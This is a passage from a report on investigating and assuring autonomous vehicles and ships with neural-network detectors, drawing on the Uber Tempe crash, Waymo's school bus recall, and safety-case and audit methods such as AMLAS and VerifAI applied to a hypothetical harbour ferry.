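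Some databases fill this gap with assumptions. The OECD's entry *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) attributes the collision, and the capsizing of a support boat that threw its captain into the water, to AI malfunctions. A program generated the entry's summary, and the OECD warns that the database does not represent its official views. The entry classifies the boats as AI systems because they navigate and make decisions autonomously. By that standard, a fault in an ordinary radio link could be recorded as an "AI failure", and anyone using such entries to count accidents caused by neural networks would overcount them.

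### Reconstructing the Uber crash in Tempe

A road accident investigation is the best guide to what investigators can learn, because there appears to be no marine investigation of comparable depth. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates marine accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

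The car's log recorded how the software classified the pedestrian and the path it predicted for her. The first detection came from radar and the later ones from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
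| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Explaining why the car failed to anticipate somebody walking steadily across the road requires knowing the software's design as well as its log. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It then predicted a path from the typical behaviour of that class of object, so it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no expected behaviour and were treated as stationary. The software therefore processed the pedestrian as a succession of new objects, and until the last moment it did not predict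 that any of them would cross the road.

A ship's planner could fail the same way if it restarted a track each time the detector switched an object's label between "fishing boat" and "buoy". In the earlier crossing, a planner that treated the other ship as stationary would calculate a CPA of 2.83 miles when the true figure was zero. An investigator could find this fault without knowing why the labels changed.

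Design documents also explained the car's behaviour in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber's engineers feared false alarms, so the software withheld braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to check the hazard or let the operator take over. After that, it would brake hard only if the car could still avoid the collision within its limits. The car could not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow it gradually.

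The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the emergency began. Immediate braking at the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so even without the delay the car would have hit the pedestrian at 30 mph or more. By this estimate, the one-second delay did less harm than the mistaken predictions in the four seconds before it.

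Other evidence concerned the operator and the car's emergency braking. Video showed that the operator had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash, and phone records showed that she was streaming a video. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. When Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a test track with a dummy, the standard car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

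The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to counter complacency among the contributing factors. None of these conclusions required an explanation of the classifier. The NTSB reasoned that a system under development will make recognition errors, so the company should have planned for them and added safeguards.

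### What the Tempe investigation left open

The NTSB did not establish why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian. One passage of its report says that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. But another passage says that the software could classify people away from crosswalks as pedestrians, and could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them that way. The lack of an allowance for jaywalkers explains why the software mispredicted her path much better than it explains why the software misclassified her. Elsewhere, the report says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

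The bicycle, the darkness or her side-on position might have caused the classifier's error. Investigators could have tested each possibility by altering the recorded sensor data, for example by removing the bicycle, and running the software again, much as Mohammad and Younis swapped parts of ships. The report describes no such experiment. It refers to machine learning in general terms and describes the classifier by its inputs and outputs. A neural network probably contributed to the misclassification, but the report does not confirm this.

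It is also unclear how far Uber fixed the problem. At the NTSB's request, Uber replayed the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software and reported that the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, and it covered only the crash that Uber's engineers had most reason to study. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version contained changes beyond those made in response to the accident, so the result does not show which change helped.

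Some of the changes deserve more confidence than others. The new software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and an engineer can read that rule and see that it helps regardless of why the label changes. But if the better recognition came from retraining, one successful replay shows only that the new network recognises this pedestrian in this recording. It might still miss somebody pushing a pram.

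Testing before the crash had not exposed the danger either. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but those trips tested for this danger only when a car met someone crossing between crosswalks at night, which the operators recalled happening only occasionally. Of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, 33 involved another vehicle striking the test car, so they provide little evidence of whether the test car would recognise a pedestrian.

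The investigation also depended on Uber's cooperation. Uber supplied the log and a playback of the sensor data, and its chief of staff sat in the NTSB's group on vehicle automation, alongside a Volvo adviser. Investigators checked the recorded speeds against data from Volvo's own control modules, and the two matched. They could not do the same for the most important column of the table, because the Volvo systems had no record of how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian. Marine investigators could face the same problem, since the MASS Code calls for logs of automated decisions but not for an independent record of what a network detected.

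### A recall that did not end the incidents

More recent investigations of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, show what can happen after a company declares a fault fixed. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing red lights while children board or leave. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began examining reports of Waymo cars passing such buses. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped or were stopping sometimes set off again before the bus switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm.

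Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, that it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. Schools in Austin, Texas, reported another violation on 1 December (CBT News, *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*), and Waymo filed its recall nine days later. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

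One of those incidents shows how complicated the causes can be. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus on 12 January, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

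The exchange shows the worker's mistake clearly, but not why the software needed the worker's input, in clear daylight, on a bus with strobing lights and two extended stop arms. The preliminary report doesn't say whether a neural network was involved or what the worker could see. Investigators may be tempted to stop at the human error because it is the part of the sequence they can understand. On an autonomous ship, the software might send an operator ashore a similar question about whether a vessel is engaged in fishing, and a wrong answer could hide a weakness in the detector that prompted the question.

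The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these findings in March 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Audacy reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* that the NTSB had added an incident from 25 March to its investigation.

The later incidents prove that the update did not eliminate illegal passes, but they don't show whether it reduced them. Suppose Waymo cars had illegally passed 12 buses in 100,000 encounters before the update and 20 in 400,000 afterwards (invented figures). Most incidents would have followed the update, although the rate had fallen from 12 to 5 per 100,000. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA has not disclosed even the total number of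 incidents. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, but a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation.

Cameras on school buses' stop arms gave investigators a record that did not come from Waymo. Few small boats carry anything similar. The Waymo recall also covered 3,067 cars, enough for repeated failures to show up within weeks of the update. If the operator of one of Japan's four ships retrained the ship's detector after a near miss, the ship might take years to meet the same conditions often enough to show whether the retraining had worked.

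## Safety cases and audits of systems that cannot be fully explained

An operator that retrains a ship's detector cannot wait years to learn whether the retraining worked. Before the ship sails again, somebody has to argue from the available evidence that it is safe enough, and an Administration or classification society has to judge that argument, which engineers call a safety case. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has to show from evidence that the system poses no unacceptable risk in the setting where people will use it. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) report in *A modular risk concept for complex systems* that interest in safety cases grew after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people.

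### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in stated conditions, such as "on this harbour crossing, in daylight, the ferry will avoid small craft". No single test can support a claim this broad, so engineers divide it into narrower ones. The camera system must find the craft in time, the planner must respond correctly, and the ferry must be able to stop. They keep dividing until they can support each claim with a test report, a proof or other evidence, and they explain why that evidence is enough. The argument covers only the stated conditions, so it no longer applies if the ferry starts running at night.

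Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are doubts that could invalidate the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. A recording in which the detector misses a kayak 50 metres ahead would rebut the claim that the camera system finds small craft in time. Evidence that the test pictures came from the same sunny afternoon as the training pictures would undercut the claim, because the test would no longer support it, though the claim could still be true.

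Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) builds the search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, into the method. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a strict rule that if investigators can neither confirm nor refute a doubt, the claim it concerns stays unsupported, and so does every claim above it. Applied literally, this rule would leave most safety cases that depend on a neural network unsupported. A reviewer can always suggest, for example, that the detector recognises kayaks by the splash of their paddles, and engineers cannot confirm or refute this by reading the weights. The paper also allows for residual doubts, some of which operators can manage by monitoring the system in use. Somebody then has to decide how much doubt to accept, and a tidy diagram of claims can make that judgement look firmer than it is. Critics cited in *Safety cases for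 frontier AI* warn of this kind of false assurance.

### A safety case for a ferry's small-craft detector

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring the safety of machine-learning components, has six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a car's camera system that looks for stop signs, and the same steps fit a ferry. Suppose a harbour ferry crosses on a fixed path at 6 knots, about 3 metres a second. A camera watches for kayaks, rowing boats and dinghies, and the ferry avoids them by slowing down or stopping.

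| Stage | Claim for the ferry | Evidence | What opacity leaves unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Finding small craft 100 metres away leaves time to stop | Hazard analysis and stopping trials | Nothing |
| Requirements | Finding each craft in 95% of video frames, in listed kinds of weather and light, is enough | Expert review and simulation | That the list includes everything the network is sensitive to |
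| Data | The pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Checks on pictures and labels | That the network learned the intended cues from them |
| Training | The type of network and its weights suit the task | Development log and internal tests | That the weights are suitable beyond the tested pictures |
| Verification | The network meets the requirements on new pictures | Independent tests and some proofs | That success carries over to untested kinds of picture |
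| Deployment | The network still works on board | Tests on the ferry's computer, then monitoring | That small changes to the weights have no unexpected effects |

The 95% comes from the stop-sign example, where the car gets many frames of each sign and can safely miss a few. Whether the ferry can safely do the same depends on why the detector misses. If each miss were independent of the last, the chance of missing a kayak in ten consecutive frames would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. But suppose the network never recognises red kayaks, which make up one in twenty of the craft on the crossing, and always recognises the rest. If each craft appears in the same number of frames, the network also succeeds in 95% of frames, but the ferry gets no warning of one craft in twenty.

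An engineer who could interpret the network might rule out the red-kayak case. If no one can interpret it, the operator should count whole encounters instead of frames. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a complete miss would support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, if the encounters were independent and typical of the crossing. This test replaces the missing explanation, but it takes much longer than counting frames.

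The list of conditions is harder to fix. Paterson and colleagues list six features, including rain, fog, glare and obstruction, each with three or four settings. These give 1,728 combinations, and they ask for pictures of every viable one. Their example has too few pictures of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. The safety case must then also claim that the network responds to synthetic rain as it does to real rain, and only tests in real rain can support that claim. Even a complete set of pictures would cover only the features that experts thought of, and the six listed do not include hull colour.

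Opacity affects the training stage most directly. The AMLAS template includes a claim that the model's parameters are appropriate for meeting the safety requirements, with the development log as evidence. The log can record how engineers obtained the weights and how the network performed in internal tests. A reviewer could also read the rules of a rule-based detector, but cannot read a network's weights in the same way, so the claim adds little to the independent tests at the next stage.

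*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, Kemna et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of evidence: observation from tests, trials and operating data; insight into how a component works inside; and circumstantial evidence about the developer's knowledge and ability. For complex systems, engineers gain insight by breaking a component into smaller ones and assuring each in turn. They can do this with the ferry and its camera system, but not with the neural network, because its neurons have no separate jobs that anyone could specify and check. The rest of the argument then has to rely on observation and circumstantial evidence.

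AMLAS was designed for networks trained on labelled examples, so it suits a detector. Paterson and colleagues say it needs further work for reinforcement learning, which most learned planners use. One team has nevertheless applied it to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car braking system that detects pedestrians, and reports 34 evidence documents. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) announced a talk by a Thales engineer on applying AMLAS to naval cameras.

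### What maritime auditors would examine

Hafver (2025) explains in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* that DNV's recommended practice for AI, DNV-RP-0671, sets requirements for the assurance process. An auditor examines the assurance argument and checks whether the knowledge behind each claim is relevant, sufficient and free of bias. The access the auditor needs therefore depends on the claim. Checking a claim about training data requires access to the data, but test results may be enough for a claim about behaviour.

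McGeorge and Glomsrud, researchers at DNV, report that a single safety case for an autonomous ferry's navigation proved impractical because it needed too many interlinked claims and the companies involved were not necessarily willing to show each other every detail. They therefore divided the case into modules joined by contracts. Each contract states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. A supplier can then support its own guarantee without showing the other suppliers its software.

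The contracts also show where a detector could undermine a sound planner. The contract published by Glomsrud and colleagues requires the planner to keep the ferry safe if it receives data on all obstacles to an agreed accuracy. No camera system can be guaranteed to find every obstacle. The contract would therefore need a maximum miss rate, and engineers would have to show that the ferry is safe enough at that rate. The published work provides contracts and a list of the evidence needed, but not a finished safety case or an assessment of a neural network.

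DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a position paper from March 2026, argues that one-time assessment cannot manage the risks of systems that change. In announcing the paper, DNV (2026) called for real-time monitoring, regular updates to the evidence and repeated review of the risks. DNV contrasts this with approvals that typically last a fixed period, such as five years. Such continuous assurance would require continuous access to operating data, which may not include the most important failures. If the ferry's camera misses a kayak that passes safely astern, the log will not include the miss unless a person or another sensor noticed the kayak.

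Germany's maritime agency, the BSH, would need much less access to a system under VerifAI, a framework it developed with the Fraunhofer Center for Maritime Logistics. In *VerifAI*, Koch, Stach and colleagues propose auditing whether a system works, rather than how. The manufacturer splits the product into modules, states the conditions in which each should work, describes the training data and proposes pass marks. The auditor then feeds in test data and compares the outputs with the right answers. The manufacturer can therefore keep the network secret, and the auditor can use the same procedure for any design.

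The study demonstrates the method on a fictitious camera that finds ships and gives their bearings. The camera is specified to recognise 95% of ships, but only cargo ships, in daylight and clear weather, with the ship rolling no more than 5 degrees. An auditor could support the 95% figure by testing the camera on 59 ships in a row without a miss. The camera could pass this test and still miss every fishing boat. The result would not mislead a crew who knew the conditions, but the display might not remind them of those conditions when the weather changed.

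In *VerifAI*, a 2024 article on the same study, Stach, Koch and colleagues add that the auditor must not test with data the manufacturer used in training. They suggest recording new data, altering existing pictures or generating artificial ones. They also want criteria for requiring a new audit, such as a software update or a change in the operating environment. The researchers surveyed 18 real products, all of which used cameras, but worked through the audit only on the invented one. They exclude any network that keeps learning after approval.

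Murray and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF would accept a network that performs poorly in some situations, provided it detects them and hands over to a person in time. An auditor would examine the limits of the approved operation, the network's estimates of its own uncertainty and the handover. One way to estimate uncertainty is to run the same picture through the network several times, with different weights switched off at random each time. If the scores for "vessel" range from 0.2 to 0.9, the system should call the operator. This method requires more access to the network than VerifAI gives, because somebody must be able to alter the network while it runs.

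The scores can also be consistent but wrong. If every run scores a kayak at about 0.03, the uncertainty estimate indicates high confidence that there is no vessel, and the operator gets no alert. The auditor would therefore have to test the uncertainty estimate on vessels the network is known to miss. Murray and colleagues recommend extensive testing of this kind, but their paper is a proposal and does not report a trial.

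*Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure* (Twomey, 2025), a York doctoral thesis, covers the ship, the control centre ashore, the links between them and the people involved, as well as the neural network, from first concept to disposal. An auditor would examine how the operator identified hazards throughout the system's life and what layers of protection, from preventing deviations to emergency response, stand between a fault and an accident. Gathering the evidence requires access to several organisations, possibly in different countries.

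Twomey applied the framework to navigation lights, anchoring, a fire in a control centre and a loss of situational awareness, and had independent experts evaluate it. These exercises test whether people can use the method, but don't measure whether ships assured by it have fewer accidents. The framework is useful for an opaque detector because analysts using it look for what else would prevent an accident if the detector failed. It does not provide the detector's failure rate, so an auditor might combine it with the VerifAI tests.

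### Testing, monitoring and overruling the network

Most of these proposals rely on simulation. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which one program generates encounters, a simulator runs the collision-avoidance system through them, and another program scores the result, partly against the COLREGs. A search then creates more encounters like those the system handled badly.

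No simulator can run every encounter. Three other ships, each described by two position coordinates, a course and a speed, add twelve numbers to a scenario. Even ten values for each number give a trillion combinations, which would take about 32 years to run at a thousand a second. Searching for failures finds many of them sooner, but the results, like those from benchmark encounters, do not give a failure rate for ordinary traffic. Vasanthan and colleagues also want experienced testers to check individual cases and judge the system's limits. With a network, that judgement may be wrong, because the network may respond differently to two encounters that look alike to a tester.

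Glomsrud and colleagues would test the planner by replacing the camera system with a model that meets the camera system's contract. This leaves the detector untested, as in the Japanese planner tests. To include the detector, the simulator has to render images of the harbour, and the network may respond to differences between rendered and real water that testers don't notice. Engineers can check for this by recreating real recordings in the simulator and comparing the network's detections on the two versions.

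An onboard monitor can warn when the network receives inputs unlike its training data. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes a similar method for a vessel's motion, which uses a digital twin (a software model that runs alongside the vessel) to warn the shipmaster before the vessel enters an unfamiliar state. The method outperformed two alternatives in most scenarios, but results varied with the vessel and the amount of noise, and it has yet to be tested on industrial vessels with real operating data.

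*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from wrong outputs. Networks also make mistakes on pictures like those they trained on. Suppose a detector misses 100 small craft in a season, 20 of them in unfamiliar conditions. A perfect monitor for unfamiliar conditions would give a warning in those 20 cases but not in the other 80. If the monitor is also a neural network, it needs its own safety case. If its developers trained it on the same pictures as the detector, both may fail on the same small craft.

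A simple checker that can overrule the network avoids some of this trouble because engineers can read it. The planner on the 17-ton boat had such a checker, which rejected headings that would lead to a collision. *ACCESS* (2024) describes an assurance case for a comparable component on an underwater vehicle. Engineers modelled its behaviour and proved that the model met a safety requirement for avoiding fixed obstacles. The argument still depends on the autopilot and the sensors, applies only when no operator is in control, and does not include systematic testing of the finished component.

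A checker's main weakness is its dependence on sensors. Like any planner, it cannot avoid a kayak that no sensor has detected. Radar can serve as a partly independent check on the camera, but a kayak barely shows up on radar. A second camera running the same network would add little if the problem came from the network's training.

When a monitor or checker finds a problem, the ship needs a fallback state or a person to take over. If the ferry first detects a kayak at 100 metres, there are 32 seconds to respond. The students who supervised eight simulated ships had at least 60 seconds before each manoeuvre, and some still misread the proposed route. The ferry should therefore start slowing at once and call the operator as it slows. If fog made eight ferries call the same operator at once and each call took a minute, the last ferry would wait seven minutes.

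Stopping suits a small ferry better than most ships. A loaded tanker may need more than a mile to stop, and a ship that stops in a narrow channel becomes an obstacle and may drift aground. Paterson and colleagues allow false stop signs in 1% of frames, so a camera taking 15 frames a second could produce 540 false detections an hour. The ferry would therefore have to wait for the same result in several frames before stopping, which would use up part of the 32 seconds.

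### Whether good performance can replace an explanation

Some people would judge a network by its record, without trying to explain its decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Shipping companies trust officers even though nobody can read their brains, and an officer's explanation of a decision may be constructed afterwards. On this view, it is unfair to insist on understanding how a network works when nobody insists on this for a drug or a person.

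The argument works well for frequent events. If the ferry meets 50 small craft a day, it meets 3,000 in two months, and observers on deck could record every one the detector missed. A low miss rate would be better evidence than a heat map of a few kayaks. An explanation would be useful mainly for suggesting further tests.

Testing by counting failures works badly for rare events. If a swimmer crosses an autonomous ferry's path once a month, observing 3,000 such encounters would take 250 years. Medicine has the same problem, since a trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000. Regulators respond by collecting reports after the drug goes on sale, when millions of people may take it. A few autonomous ships cannot produce reports on that scale. The ferry operator could stage encounters with a dummy, but 3,000 passes by the same dummy would not show how the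 system responds to 3,000 different swimmers.

Examiners of ships' officers rely on what they already know about people, which the comparison with officers overlooks. An examiner who has seen a candidate spot a yellow kayak does not repeat the test with a red one, because people who can see one can generally see the other. Years of experience with human eyesight and judgement allow examiners to generalise from a few tests to many situations. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a new network, which may detect yellow kayaks but miss red ones. An explanation that reliably showed what the network used to detect objects would help fill this gap, but a heat map is not reliable just because it looks sensible.

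Under the equivalence principle, an unconventional ship design should be at least as safe as a conventional one. Vasanthan and colleagues note that human behaviour is hard to measure, so it is difficult to say what standard an autonomous system must meet. If nobody knows how often officers miss kayaks on a crossing, nobody can tell from a network's low miss rate whether it does better than the officers.

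Copies of the same detector also share faults, which can make two ships more likely to fail together than if each relied on its own officer. Suppose each of two officers has a 1% chance of failing to notice the other's ship in time. If their mistakes are independent, both fail in 1 encounter in 10,000. Two ships using copies of a detector with the same 1% miss rate could both fail when conditions defeat it, in the worst case in 1 encounter in 100. The COLREGs rely on the second ship being able to act when the first does not. A fault shared across a fleet weakens this protection, and the detector's average miss rate does not show by how much. Different sensors or separately developed detectors would reduce the risk if tests showed that they failed in different conditions.

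A good record applies only until the next software update. A company may retrain its detector every month, whereas aspirin contains the same molecule every year. With 50 small craft a day, the ferry would meet about 1,500 between monthly updates, enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 500 but not a stronger one. The operator can recover some of the lost evidence by running each new version on old recordings. This works for a detector, because its output would not have changed how a recorded kayak moved. It works less well for a planner, because a different turn would have changed what the other ships did next.

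Developers who see the same recordings every month will also start to fit the network to them. An auditor could keep some recordings secret, add new ones regularly and test every update on them before it goes on board. Observers or independent sensors would have to mark the craft in those recordings, because the detector's own log would leave out any kayaks it missed.
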